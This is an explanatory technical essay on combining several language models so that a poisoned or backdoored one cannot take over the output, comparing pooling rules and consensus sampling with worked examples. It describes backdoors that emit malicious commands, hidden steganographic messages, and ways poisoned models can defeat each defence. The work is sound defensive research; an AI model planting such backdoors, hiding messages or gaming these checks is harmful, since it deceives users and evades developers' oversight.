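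The logarithmic pool changes in the same direction but much more slowly. For small $\varepsilon$, the odds of X against the other two tokens are approximately

$$\frac{p_{\text{log}}(X)}{1 - p_{\text{log}}(X)} \approx \frac{0.022}{\varepsilon^{0.2}}.$$

Because the exponent is 0.2, the poisoned model has to cut the probabilities of A and B by a factor of 100,000 to multiply the odds of X by ten. The logarithmic pool becomes worse than the linear pool when $\varepsilon$ falls below about four in a million, and it makes X more likely than not when $\varepsilon$ falls below about five in a billion.

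A puzzle by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh shows that rescaling can do this even when nobody is dishonest. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) describes one doctor who gives meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a brain tumor 0.01, and another who gives concussion 0.99 and a tumor 0.01. Dempster's rule, which in this case multiplies the doctors' probabilities and rescales the results, concludes that the patient certainly has a tumor. Each doctor gives the other's main diagnosis a probability of zero, so the tumor has the only nonzero product, 0.0001, and dividing it by itself gives 1. The minimum and logarithmic pools also return 1, while the linear pool leaves the tumor at 0.01.

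*Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares several rules on a version of the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Dempster's rule again gives the minority diagnosis a probability of 1. A rule that skips rescaling gives it 0.01 and assigns the other 0.99 to "any of the three", leaving the diagnosis undecided.

A language model system can do something similar by abstaining. If it uses the minimum pool's scores without rescaling them, it outputs X on at most 1 percent of requests, however extreme the poisoned model is. The system answers 11 percent of requests in the second row of the table and only 1.1 percent in the third, but 91 percent of the answers in the third row are still X. A user who keeps asking until the system answers therefore gets answers from the rescaled distribution, so the protection depends on users accepting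 the abstention.

Consensus sampling has a related weakness. According to *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), poisoned models can give safe answers very low probability, which raises the relative chance that consensus sampling accepts an unsafe one.

### Are such extreme probabilities realistic?

A backdoored model can easily be extreme enough to defeat the minimum pool in this example. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open models of seven or eight billion parameters on data in which 10 percent of the examples were poisoned, all with the same target output, such as a command that downloads and runs a malicious program. When the trigger appeared, the models produced the target with unusually high and steady confidence. The paper's detector flags a run of more than ten tokens that each have a probability above 0.99, and it caught nearly all the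 backdoored outputs in most settings.

Repetition explains this. With 10,000 training examples, a poisoning rate of 10 percent and three passes through the data, the model trains on the target 3,000 times and on each clean example only three times. If the poisoned model in the example gave X a probability of exactly 99 percent and split the rest between A and B, the minimum pool would give X 50 percent, the linear pool 20.6 percent and the logarithmic pool 6 percent.

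The extreme probabilities can also persist through a whole planted sentence. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a proof that once the first target token is in place, the expected probability of each later one stays above a high lower bound. The proof relies on specific assumptions about how the attacker trains the backdoor. If a pool outputs the first target token, it may therefore face the same problem at the next one.

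However, the example is unfavorable to the minimum pool because the clean models give X a probability as high as 0.01. This is plausible for a brand name in an answer about drinks, but much too high for the start of a malicious command in an answer about history. If the clean models gave X a probability of one in a million and the poisoned model gave A and B 0.005 each, X would have a probability of just 0.01 percent under the minimum pool, compared with about 20 percent under the linear pool. To make X the most likely token under the minimum pool, the poisoned model has to give each good token a lower probability than the clean models give X.

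A planted preference or a habit of giving bad advice can appear in many wordings, so it may also be less extreme than a backdoor with one fixed output. If so, the first two rows of the table may be a better guide than the last two.

### How far one model can move each pool

The same limits hold for any number of tokens. Let the poisoned models have total weight $w$, and let $p_c$ and $p_b$ be the weighted averages of the clean and poisoned models. For any event $E$, the linear pool is

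$$p_{\text{lin}}(E) = (1-w)\,p_c(E) + w\,p_b(E) \le (1-w)\,p_c(E) + w.$$

The poisoned models can raise an event's probability by at most $w$, and by that much only if the clean models give the event zero probability. In the example, the pooled probability can be at most 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.208, and the last two rows of the table nearly reach this value.

*On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) uses the same decomposition to explain why averaging predictions is safer than averaging the models' internal parameters. In federated learning, many participants train on their own data and a central server combines the results. If the server averages parameters, which have no upper limit, one hostile participant can force any result it likes by sending numbers large enough to cancel out the others. It can't do this if the server averages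 predictions, because they are probabilities between 0 and 1.

In one image-classification experiment, parameter averaging collapsed when 10 percent of the participants were hostile and sent random noise. Prediction averaging lost little accuracy even when 45 percent were hostile and voted together for random labels. This result is less reassuring about backdoors than about overall accuracy. An attacker would still succeed if a planted behavior appeared in a fifth of the answers to a triggered prompt, and the behavior would hardly affect a test on ordinary prompts.

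The logarithmic pool has no such limit. For any two tokens,

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{log}}(X)}{p_{\text{log}}(A)} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log \frac{p_i(X)}{p_i(A)}.$$

This is also an average, but of logarithms, which have no upper or lower limit. One model can therefore move the result by any amount, just as one absurd measurement can ruin an average of people's heights.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, see this sensitivity as an advantage when the experts are honest. If one expert assigns two outcomes probabilities of 0.001 and 0.999 and the other assigns 0.5 to each, the logarithmic pool returns about 0.03 and 0.97, and the linear pool returns roughly 0.25 and 0.75. It makes sense to follow the first expert, who seems better informed.

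Their argument assumes that each expert is calibrated, meaning, for example, that outcomes to which the expert gives a 10 percent chance happen 10 percent of the time. They show that without calibration, an adversary can make one expert so confidently wrong that the pool's loss grows without bound. They can relax the assumption somewhat, as long as no expert understates an outcome's probability by more than a constant factor. A poisoned model that gives A a probability of 10⁻¹² when it should be 0.60 violates even this weaker condition.

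For the minimum pool, one clean model $c$ is enough to give the bound

$$p_{\text{min}}(X) \le \frac{p_c(X)}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the overlap of all the models, clean and poisoned. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, use a bound of this kind to limit copying. They ask for a model whose probability of reproducing a protected work is at most $2^k$ times that of a model that never saw it. For the minimum pool, $k$ is at most $\log_2(1/Z)$, which is 3.2 bits in the second row of the table and 6.5 bits in the third. In the copyright setting, the models have no reason to disagree on purpose. A poisoned model can make $Z$ as small as it likes, and the bound soon exceeds 1 and becomes useless.

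If fewer than half the models are poisoned, the median pool's raw score for a token must lie between the lowest and highest probabilities that the clean models give it, as Kalai and colleagues note in a proof about the median's safety. This is because at least one clean probability is at or above the median and at least one is at or below it. When the clean models are identical, as in the example, a poisoned minority can't change anything. When they differ, the raw scores may sum to less than one, and rescaling can still push X above the clean range.

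### When one source raises a single token

The earlier result, in which one of two teachers made a token ten times as likely, is a special case. Suppose that one model with weight $w$ multiplies the base probability of X by $1 + d$, and all the other models stay at the base probabilities $p_0$. Each pool then multiplies the base probability of X by the factor below. The formula for the minimum assumes that the changed model raises the probability of X only, and the formula for the median assumes at least three equally weighted models.

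| Pool | Factor for X |
|---|---|
| Linear | $1 + wd$ |
| Logarithmic | $(1+d)^w / Z$, which is at least $(1+d)^w$ |
| Minimum | $1 / (1 - d\,p_0(X))$ |
| Median | 1 |

Narang and colleagues prove the linear and logarithmic results for two equally weighted models. The logarithmic pool's $Z$ can't exceed 1, because a geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, and the arithmetic means sum to 1. Therefore, dividing by $Z$ can't make the factor smaller.

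In the main example, the poisoned model raises X from 0.01 to 0.90, so $1 + d$ is 90. The linear factor is 18.8. The logarithmic factor is $90^{0.2}$, or 2.46, divided by 0.648, which gives 3.8. The minimum's factor is 1/0.11, or 9.1.

The results are quite different when the poisoned model makes only a small change. If it doubles the probability of X from 0.01 to 0.02, the pooled probability of X rises by a factor of 1.2 under the linear pool, about 1.15 under the logarithmic pool and 1.01 under the minimum pool. The logarithmic pool hardly improves on the linear pool here because $(1+d)^w$ is close to $1 + wd$ for small $d$. The minimum pool does very well because the poisoned model has moved only a hundredth of its total probability. The minimum pool is therefore attractive against a slight bias, while the logarithmic pool is more attractive when the bias is strong but not extreme.

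### Can a floor prevent the takeover?

One remedy is to set a floor on the probability that any model can give a token. Allard and colleagues suggest a floor of 0.001 for small sets of outcomes. With that floor, X could reach at most 8.1 percent in the logarithmic pool, but it could still reach 83 percent in the minimum pool because the floor is well below the 0.01 that the clean models give X.

Even that floor is impossible for a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, because a minimum of 0.001 per token would add up to a total probability of at least 100. The floor has to be well below one in 100,000 to leave room for the model to favor some tokens over others. At one in ten million, the floor takes up 1 percent of the total probability, but the poisoned model's behavior still gets about 36 percent of the probability shared by A, B and X in the logarithmic pool, and practically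 all of it in the minimum pool.

Some commercial services report probabilities for only the most likely tokens, which can accidentally make the problem worse. A developer who treats the missing probabilities as zero gives every model an absolute veto over every token not on its list. When Narang and colleagues pooled two models this way, the models' lists often had no token in common, so the minimum pool abstained. A developer could instead limit how far any model may depart from the others, but that makes the rule less like a minimum and more like a median.

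### When more models are poisoned

The median completely suppresses the poisoned behavior in the main example, but it abruptly stops doing so when poisoned models become the majority. The next table uses the moderate poison of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 and varies only the number of poisoned models.

| Poisoned models out of five | Linear | Logarithmic | Minimum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8% | 3.8% | 9.1% | 1% |
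| 2 | 36.6% | 13.3% | 9.1% | 1% |
| 3 | 54.4% | 37.4% | 9.1% | 90% |
| 4 | 72.2% | 69.9% | 9.1% | 90% |

The linear pool gets worse by the same amount with each poisoned model. The minimum pool doesn't get worse after the first, because further identical poisoned models can't lower the scores any more. It keeps X below 10 percent as long as one model is clean and the poisoned ones aren't too extreme. If the poisoned models gave A and B only 10⁻¹² each, one would ruin the minimum pool, while the median would still withstand two.

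Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, the share of bad inputs at which a method can give an arbitrarily bad result. An ordinary average of numbers of unlimited size has a breakdown point of zero, since one bad value is enough. The same is true of the logarithmic pool, because it averages logarithms. The median's breakdown point is one half. The breakdown point is less useful for the linear pool, because its inputs can't exceed 1 and the damage grows in proportion to the poisoned weight.

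Under the quorum rule, raising the score of X above the clean range takes $q$ of the $n$ models, and lowering the score of A below it takes $n - q + 1$. With five models, the minimum ($q = 5$) requires all five to raise a score but only one to lower it. With $q = 4$, the numbers are four and two. The median ($q = 3$) requires three for either, so it tolerates the most poisoned models, two, when they might raise some scores and lower others.

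A quorum of four out of five is still worth considering. In the main example it gives X 1 percent in every row, as the median does, because one model can't lower the fourth-largest value. With three moderately poisoned models, it gives X 9.1 percent, while the median gives it 90 percent. But two extremely poisoned models could block A and B and leave almost all the probability to X.

### Where the median does badly

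With two models, the median is the same as the mean. If one is clean and the other has the moderate poison, the median and linear pools both put X at 45.5 percent, compared with 23 percent for the logarithmic pool and 9.1 percent for the minimum. The same happens with four models if two are poisoned, since the median then averages one clean and one poisoned value. A developer with two suppliers therefore gains nothing by using the median instead of the mean, and one with four can withstand only one bad supplier, the same number as with three.

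Even when most models are clean, the median may not fully suppress the poisoned models' behavior if the clean models disagree. Suppose there are three ordinary wordings, A, B and C, and a poisoned one, X. Each of three clean models gives a different ordinary wording a probability of 0.97 and gives the other two and X 0.01 each. Two poisoned models give X 0.97 and each ordinary wording 0.01. At least three of the five models give each token 0.01, so all four medians are 0.01. Rescaling the medians to sum to 1 gives X a probability of 25 percent.

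The median and minimum pools both give X 25 percent, while the linear pool gives it 39 percent and the logarithmic pool 45 percent. The median is therefore still tied for the best result, although 25 percent is far above the clean models' 1 percent.

The problem gets worse if the clean models assign each other's wordings even lower probabilities than X. Suppose each clean model gives its top wording 0.988, the other two wordings 0.001 each and X 0.01, while the two poisoned models give X 0.997 and the ordinary wordings 0.001 each. The medians are 0.001 for A, B and C and 0.01 for X, so X gets 77 percent after rescaling. The minimum pool also gives X 77 percent, and the logarithmic pool gives it 84 percent. The linear pool is now the safest of the four, at 40 percent.

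In both cases, the clean models all give X a low probability, but the median compares only one token at a time. If A, B and C are three ways to say the same thing, a developer could merge them before pooling. Each clean model would then give the merged outcome 99 percent, and the median pool would give X 1 percent. The linear pool would still give X 40 percent, because merging the other outcomes never changes X's share. The median's protection therefore depends partly on how the possible answers are divided, and a vocabulary of word pieces divides them somewhat arbitrarily.

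### Falling back on the base model

The base-relative minimum avoids the takeover in the main example, but the poisoned model can still block an improvement. Suppose the base model gives A, B and X probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. Training has raised the probability of A in the clean models, which give the usual 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01.

The clean models raise A and the poisoned model lowers it, so the rule keeps A at its base probability of 0.50. All five models lower B, and the smallest decrease leaves it at 0.39. Only the poisoned model raises X, so X stays at 0.01. Dividing by the sum of these scores, 0.90, gives X a final probability of 1.1 percent. This result is the same whether the poisoned model gives A and B 0.05 or 10⁻¹², because the rule uses only the smallest decrease that all the models share. But A ends at 56 percent instead of the clean models' 60 percent.

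In general, if even one model $c$ is clean, each raw score must lie between that model's probability and the base model's, because the rule never moves the base probability past any fine-tuned model's. Since the score is never below the smaller of $p_0$ and $p_c$, the final probability of X satisfies

$$p_{\Delta}(X) \le \frac{\max\{p_0(X),\, p_c(X)\}}{\sum_v \min\{p_0(v),\, p_c(v)\}}.$$

The denominator is the overlap between the base model and a clean model, which the attacker can't change. This is much better than in the ordinary minimum pool, where the poisoned model can shrink the denominator. But the bound is useful only if the base model rarely produces X and clean fine-tuning hasn't changed the probabilities too much.

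Narang and colleagues give two examples of how the two minimum rules differ. In one, the base model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. One source raises the second token to 0.92 and cuts the third to 0.03, while the other gives the three tokens 0.15, 0.05 and 0.80. The ordinary minimum gives the second token 38 percent and the third 23 percent. The base-relative rule returns the base probabilities exactly, because the two sources move each token's probability in opposite directions.

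The other example favors the ordinary minimum. The base probabilities are the same, but one source gives the tokens 0.50, 0.50 and 0, and the other gives them 0.38, 0 and 0.62. Both sources raise the first token above its base probability, so it may well reflect the skill the developer wanted. The ordinary minimum gives this token a probability of 1 because it is the only one to which both sources give a nonzero probability. The base-relative minimum gives it 0.30 because it restores the other two tokens to their base scores.

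### Unequal weights

In the linear and logarithmic pools, doubling a model's weight has the same effect as adding a copy of it. If the moderately poisoned model has a weight of 0.4, X rises to 36.6 percent in the linear pool and 13.3 percent in the logarithmic pool, the same as with two poisoned models out of five.

Lowering the poisoned model's weight is particularly effective in the logarithmic pool because the weight is an exponent. If the poisoned model gives A and B 10⁻¹² each, cutting its weight from 0.2 to 0.05 lowers X from 85 percent to 4.7 percent. In the linear pool, the same cut lowers X from 20.8 percent to 6 percent. Weights have no effect in the minimum pool as long as each is above zero. Another option is a weighted median, which sorts the models by their probability for a token and takes the value at which the cumulative weight reaches half. It resists any poisoned group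 with less than half the total weight.

It is hard to know which model should have less weight. Neyman and Roughgarden study how to learn good weights from the experts' past predictions. This works for honest experts of different quality, but a backdoored model can predict excellently until its trigger appears, so it may well receive a high weight. Weights based on what the developer knows about the suppliers are safer in this respect, though the developer may not know which suppliers are hostile.

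### Temperature and the top token

Developers often adjust a model's randomness with a temperature $T$. The software raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so a temperature below 1 favors likely tokens. In the logarithmic pool, this multiplies all the weights by $1/T$. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) treats the usual logarithmic pool as a special case of a wider family whose weights can have any sum. At a temperature of 0.5, each weight doubles and the weights sum to 2 instead of 1, so the pool no longer satisfies external Bayesianity.

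Whether a low temperature helps depends on which token has the highest pooled probability. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each pooled probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the main example, this cuts X from 18.8 to 9.3 percent in the linear pool, from 3.8 to 0.3 percent in the logarithmic pool and from 9.1 to 2 percent in the minimum pool. But when the poisoned model gives A and B 0.0005 each, X is already the most likely token in the minimum pool, and the low temperature raises it from 90.9 to 99.5 percent.

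The order of operations also matters for linear pooling. If the same temperature is applied to each model before pooling rather than after, the poisoned model becomes almost certain of X and keeps its full weight, so X ends at 19.9 percent instead of 9.3 percent. The logarithmic pool gives the same result in either order.

Always taking the most likely token, the limit as the temperature approaches zero, makes the outcome for each prompt all or nothing. With one poisoned model, the linear pool chooses A in every row of the first table, so a behavior that appeared in a fifth of its random draws disappears. The median also chooses A in every row, but the minimum pool switches to X by the third row and the logarithmic pool by the fourth.

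This makes the linear pool look much safer, but only when the clean models share a clear favorite. If one of five equally weighted models is certain of X, the linear pool chooses X whenever the clean models' favorite leads X by less than 25 percentage points in their own average. With two such models and three clean ones, as in the main example, X gets 40.6 percent and A gets 36 percent. If the three clean models each strongly prefer a different wording, X gets 40 percent and each ordinary wording just under 20 percent, so taking the top token would produce the planted behavior every time.

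## What can be guaranteed when most of the models are clean?

In the examples so far, the median pool sometimes removed a planted behavior entirely and sometimes let it reach 77 percent, even though most of the models were clean in both cases. A theorem by Kalai and colleagues explains the difference. It gives an upper limit on the median pool's risk that depends on how often the clean models misbehave and how much they overlap, neither of which the attacker can change.

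Let $U$ be any set of unwanted answers, and call the total probability that a model or a pool gives to $U$ its risk. Suppose that the clean models, $S$, are more than half of all the models and have an overlap $\Delta(S)$ above zero. Then

$$p_{\text{med}}(U) \le \frac{\sum_{i \in S} p_i(U)}{\Delta(S)}.$$

For example, if four clean models each have a risk of one in a million and their overlap is 0.5, the median pool's risk is at most eight in a million.

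The proof starts from the clean models being a majority, so the median score of each answer lies between the lowest and highest probabilities the clean models give it. The highest of these is at most their sum, so the medians of the answers in $U$ add up to at most the sum of the clean models' risks. Over all answers, the lowest clean probabilities add up to $\Delta(S)$, so the medians add up to at least $\Delta(S)$. Rescaling divides the medians' total over $U$ by their total over all answers, which gives the bound.

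For a single outcome, one can skip the step from the highest clean probability to the sum, and the bound becomes

$$p_{\text{med}}(X) \le \frac{\max_{i \in S} p_i(X)}{\Delta(S)}.$$

In the five-model example, the clean models are identical and give X 0.01, so the bound is 1 percent. When three clean models each preferred a different wording, their overlap was only 0.04, or 0.013 in the worse case, which gives bounds of 25 and 77 percent. The median pool's results were exactly these values, so the poisoned models in those examples could not have done more damage.

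The theorem holds for every set of answers at once, so the developer doesn't need to define $U$. But they can't calculate the bound without knowing which models are clean.

### Why is the median hard to use on whole answers?

The median score of one finished answer is easy to compute, because each model can score it. Rescaling is hard because $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ answers of a hundred tokens.

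Writing the answer one token at a time doesn't avoid this sum. To choose the first token correctly, the software would need the total median score of all the answers that begin with it, which the models' probabilities for that token alone don't provide. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that exact sampling is generally intractable for this reason. The paper's approximate method extends many partial answers side by side, repeatedly copying the promising ones and dropping the others. It is only guaranteed to reach the right distribution as the number of partial answers goes to infinity. The linear pool avoids this problem because the software can pick a model at random and use it to write the whole answer.

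Another approach is rejection sampling. The software draws answers from a distribution that is easy to sample, such as the linear pool, and keeps each with a probability chosen so that the kept answers follow the target distribution. In principle this works for the median, because the median is never more than twice the mean. But the less the models agree, the more draws it takes, and with long answers the software might effectively never finish. According to Kalai and colleagues, nobody knows an efficient way to sample from the median. Their algorithm, consensus sampling, returns no answer if a fixed number of tries all fail.

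### Consensus sampling, step by step

Kalai and colleagues are mainly concerned with harms that inspection can't reliably find, such as a hidden vulnerability in a long program or a message concealed in an ordinary-looking text or image (steganography). Even if nobody can see anything wrong with an answer, the models' probabilities can reveal a hidden message, because the model that planted it often assigns that answer a much higher probability than the others do.

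The developer chooses $s$, the number of models assumed to be clean, and $R$, the maximum number of tries. For each prompt, the software does the following:

1. It picks one of the $n$ models at random and lets that model write an answer $y$.
2. It computes the probability of $y$ under all $n$ models and sorts the results from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}(y) \le \dots \le p_{(n)}(y)$.
3. It returns $y$ with the probability below, which is the mean of the $s$ smallest values divided by the mean of all of them.
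4. If it doesn't return $y$, it starts again, and after $R$ failed tries it abstains.

$$a_s(y) = \frac{\left(p_{(1)}(y) + \dots + p_{(s)}(y)\right) / s}{\left(p_1(y) + \dots + p_n(y)\right) / n}$$

If all the models assign the answer the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the software always accepts it. If one model assigns the answer a probability of 0.9 and the other four assign it almost none, the ratio with $s = 4$ is close to zero.

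The chance that a try returns $y$ is the chance of drawing it times the chance of accepting it. The chance of drawing it is the mean of all the probabilities, which cancels the denominator of $a_s(y)$ and leaves

$$g_s(y) = \frac{1}{s} \sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y).$$

The software's answers therefore follow a new pooling rule, the mean $g_s(y)$ of the $s$ smallest probabilities, divided by $Z = \sum_y g_s(y)$. The software never has to calculate $Z$, which is the chance that a single try succeeds.

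With $s = 1$, $g_s$ is the lowest probability, so the returned answers follow the minimum pool and $Z$ is the overlap of all the models. Kalai and colleagues compare this case to the copyright-protection method of Vyas and colleagues, which trains models on separate parts of the data and favors what they have in common. With $s = n$, $g_s$ is the ordinary mean, so the software accepts every first draw and the answers follow the linear pool. Values of $s$ in between give a trimmed mean that discards only the largest probabilities.

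The table applies each value of $s$ to the five-model example, in which the poisoned model gives A a probability of 0.05, B 0.05 and X 0.90.

| s | Score for A | Score for B | Score for X | X among answers | Abstains, R = 1 | Abstains, R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (minimum pool) | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 9.1% | 89.0% | 70.5% |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.220 | 0.010 | 1.8% | 44.5% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.417 | 0.277 | 0.010 | 1.4% | 29.7% | 2.6% |
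| 4 | 0.463 | 0.305 | 0.010 | 1.3% | 22.3% | 1.1% |
| 5 (linear pool) | 0.490 | 0.322 | 0.188 | 18.8% | 0% | 0% |

The correct value, $s = 4$, gives the best result. It discards the poisoned model's 0.90 for X and averages its low probabilities for A and B with three clean ones, so they do little damage. Overstating the number of clean models is much worse than understating it. If two models had this poison and the developer still used $s = 4$, X would make up 30 percent of answers. With $s = 3$ it would make up 2.5 percent, but the rule would abstain on 21 percent of requests when $R = 3$. A developer who isn't sure should probably set $s$ to a bare majority, which raises X only from 1.3 to 1.4 percent when one model is poisoned.

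### The risk bound

A single try returns an unwanted answer with probability $\sum_{y \in U} g_s(y)$. For any answer, the mean of the $s$ smallest probabilities can't exceed the mean over any other $s$ models, including the $s$ models with the lowest risk. With $R$ tries the chance is at most $R$ times as large. If $q$ is the distribution of the algorithm's output, then

$$q(U) \le R \cdot \frac{p_{(1)}(U) + \dots + p_{(s)}(U)}{s},$$

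where $p_{(i)}(U)$ is the $i$-th smallest of the models' risks. In words, the risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the safest $s$ models. This bound, unlike the median theorem, needs neither a clean majority nor any overlap. With $s = 1$ it holds even if only one model is clean.

The strongly poisoned model, which assigns probability 0.0005 to each of A and B and 0.999 to X, shows how much protection the guarantee gives without overlap. With $s = 1$, a try succeeds with probability 0.011 and returns X with probability 0.01.

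| R | Abstains | Returns X | Bound on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 10 | 89.5% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 33.1% | 60.8% | 100% |

The bound holds in every row, but only because the system usually abstains. As before, 91 percent of the answers it gives are X. Each user retry in effect raises $R$, so the developer would also have to limit retries. With $s = 4$ and the same poisoned model, only 1.3 percent of answers are X, and the system abstains on 1.5 percent of requests at $R = 3$.

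The bound is a multiple of the clean models' risk, so it is useful only when that risk is very small. In a talk on his work with colleagues, Adam Kalai said that current models might have a 5 percent chance of falling for a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat their safety training. Ten times that is 50 percent, which is useless as a guarantee. But a well-behaved model should almost never hide a message or plant a vulnerability, so ten times that risk is still small.

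The algorithm also suits backdoors better than jailbreaks. To defeat it, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than $n - s$ models, whereas some jailbreaks already work on many models from different developers.

The proof assumes that the software knows the true probabilities. Suppose a poisoned model always writes the same malicious answer but reports the same tiny probability for it as the clean models do. The ratio is then 1, and the software accepts the malicious answer whenever it picks that model. This could be a problem for a developer who buys answers and probabilities from outside services, but not for one who runs all the fine-tuned copies and reads the probabilities directly.

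### How often does it abstain?

Each try fails with probability $1 - Z$, so the algorithm abstains with probability exactly

$$q(\text{abstain}) = (1 - Z)^R.$$

$Z$ depends partly on the poisoned models, so Kalai and colleagues also prove a lower bound on it that depends only on the clean ones. Suppose at least $s$ models are clean, with $s > n/2$, and let $\Delta^*$ be the greatest overlap among any $n - s + 1$ of them. For any answer, at most $n - s$ models can assign a probability above the $s$-th smallest, so at least one member of this group must assign that probability or less. The $s$-th smallest probability is therefore at least the lowest in the group, and summing over all answers gives $Z \ge \Delta^*/s$. For example, if two of three models are clean and overlap by 0.2, $Z$ is at least 0.1 and the algorithm abstains with probability at most $0.9^R$.

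When all the clean models overlap well, one can do better by counting. At most $n - s$ of the $s$ smallest probabilities come from poisoned models, which leaves at least $2s - n$ clean ones, so

$$Z \ge \frac{2s - n}{s}\, \Delta(S).$$

For five models with $s = 4$ and identical clean models, this gives 0.75. The actual value with the strongly poisoned model is 0.753, so that model does almost as much harm as any single model can.

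Without a clean majority, there is no such limit. If at least $s$ models are poisoned, they can all give every good answer probability zero, so the $s$ smallest probabilities for each good answer are zero. The risk bound still holds if $s$ models are clean, but the attacker can keep the system from answering.

In the three-model example, getting abstention below 1 percent could take 44 tries, which seems to multiply the risk by 44. It doesn't, because the exact multiplier is

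$$\frac{1 - (1-Z)^R}{Z},$$

which can never exceed $1/Z$. With $Z$ at least 0.1, the risk is at most ten times the clean average however long the software keeps trying. A small $R$ matters mainly when the developer doubts that the clean models overlap.

That doubt is often justified, because overlap tends to fall as answers get longer. The choice of $s$ can also make a large difference. In a test by Narang and colleagues with three clean models out of four, consensus sampling returned 2 of 80 medical answers at $s = 1$ and 78 at $s = 3$.

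Kalai and colleagues suggest ways to increase overlap. A small model that the developer trusts could write every answer, with each large model contributing only a short hint. The candidate answers would then all come from the same model under slightly different instructions. A developer could also restrict the answer format, since models are more likely to give the same chemical formula than the same essay.

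A cruder option is to multiply each acceptance probability by $2^L$, up to a maximum of 1. This greatly reduces abstention, but it multiplies the risk bound by $2^L$. The justification is that an attacker who doesn't know the clean models' probabilities may not be able to exploit the looser acceptance rule. This may well be true, but it is an unproven assumption about the attacker.

### In what sense is it optimal?

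Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method using the same models can match consensus sampling on both abstention and worst-case risk. To measure the worst case, they divide the pool's probability for each answer by the average probability that a group of $s$ models gives it, and repeat this for every possible group of that size. The largest ratio measures how badly the pool could do if that answer were unwanted and that group were the clean one.

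If a pool never abstains, its worst-case ratio is at least $1/Z$, and only the rescaled mean of the $s$ smallest probabilities achieves this minimum. Any other pool must give some answer more probability than this rule does, so its ratio for that answer exceeds $1/Z$ when the clean models are the $s$ models that give the answer the least probability. Abstaining half the time halves every ratio, so the best possible tradeoff between abstention and the worst-case ratio is a straight line, and each choice of $R$ gives a point on it.

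Consensus sampling doesn't always return the fewest unwanted answers. In the five-model example with $s = 4$, X makes up 1.3 percent of its answers but only 1 percent of the median pool's. The median pool has a slightly worse maximum ratio, 1.297 compared with 1.286, and that maximum occurs at A. If A were the unwanted token and the four clean models included the one that gives it 0.05, the median pool would be the riskier choice. That case doesn't matter to someone who knows X is the planted behavior, but the algorithm has to allow for it because it has no information about which token is unwanted.

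Kalai and colleagues note that step 3 can use the $s$-th smallest probability instead of the sum of the $s$ smallest without changing any of the bounds. With five models and $s = 3$, the $s$-th smallest is the median, so a developer could sample from the median pool over whole answers if the system is allowed to abstain. In the five-model example, each try would succeed a third of the time, compared with 70 percent for the mean of the three smallest.

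If one model is much better than the others, any algorithm that requires the models to agree will tend to reject its best answers, because they look like outliers. Kalai and colleagues accept this drawback because the best model could also be the malicious one. They mention Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST approved before people discovered that the National Security Agency had planted a backdoor in it.

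### How much can a hidden message leak?

A poisoned model could hide a secret, such as a password, in harmless-looking answers. Kalai and colleagues show that each response can leak at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits beyond what the clean models would reveal.

The proof replaces the real algorithm with an imaginary one that gives the same results. The imaginary one draws $R$ answers from the clean models alone. It then considers each answer in turn, accepting it with probability equal to the sum of the $s$ smallest probabilities the models give it, divided by the sum of the clean models' probabilities for it. Each round returns any given answer $y$ with probability $g_s(y)$, as in the real algorithm. The poisoned models can affect only which of the $R$ answers the user gets, or whether the user gets one at all. This choice among $R + 1$ possibilities carries at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits.

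At $R = 1$, the limit is one bit, because the poisoned models can influence only whether the system answers. At $R = 4$, it is 2.3 bits. The same limit holds for mutual information when the prompt is fixed and for maximal leakage when it varies, both standard measures of leakage.

These limits apply to each response separately, so leakage can add up over many responses. A 20-digit number contains about 66 bits, and at $R = 4$ the bound rules out leaking all of it in fewer than 29 responses, but not in 29 or more. Similarly, *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) points out that the copyright guarantee of Vyas and colleagues does not cover a user who sends many prompts.

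### Two experiments with hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues first tested the algorithm on random strings of 64 bits. One clean source made every string equally likely, and the other made each bit a 1 with probability 0.52. The poisoned source was uniform except that it set $m$ secret positions to an $m$-bit message. They varied $m$ from 1 to 16 and $R$ from 1 to 5, used $s = 2$, and ran 20,000 trials for each combination. As the theory predicts, the algorithm suppressed long messages much more than short ones, and abstained less as $R$ rose.

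The share of returned strings that contain the message falls quickly as the message gets longer. If we ignore the slight difference between the clean sources, the share is $2/(2^m + 1)$ for a message of $m$ bits. For one bit, that is two thirds, the same as in the linear pool. Clean strings contain a one-bit message half the time by chance, so there is hardly anything to detect. For four bits, the share is 12 percent, compared with 37.5 percent in the linear pool. For sixteen bits, it is about 0.003 percent, compared with 33 percent.

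The other experiment used images from Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that produces an image as a series of tokens. Each of 30 prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", had three image sources. Two were ordinary, and the third produced images containing a hidden, made-up 20-digit credit card number. These images looked as ordinary as the rest, and the decoder recovered the number from all 150 of them.

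| Method | Images with a hidden number | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 33% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 0 of 30 | 37% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 0 of 30 | 23% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 0 of 30 | 10% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0 of 30 | 0% |

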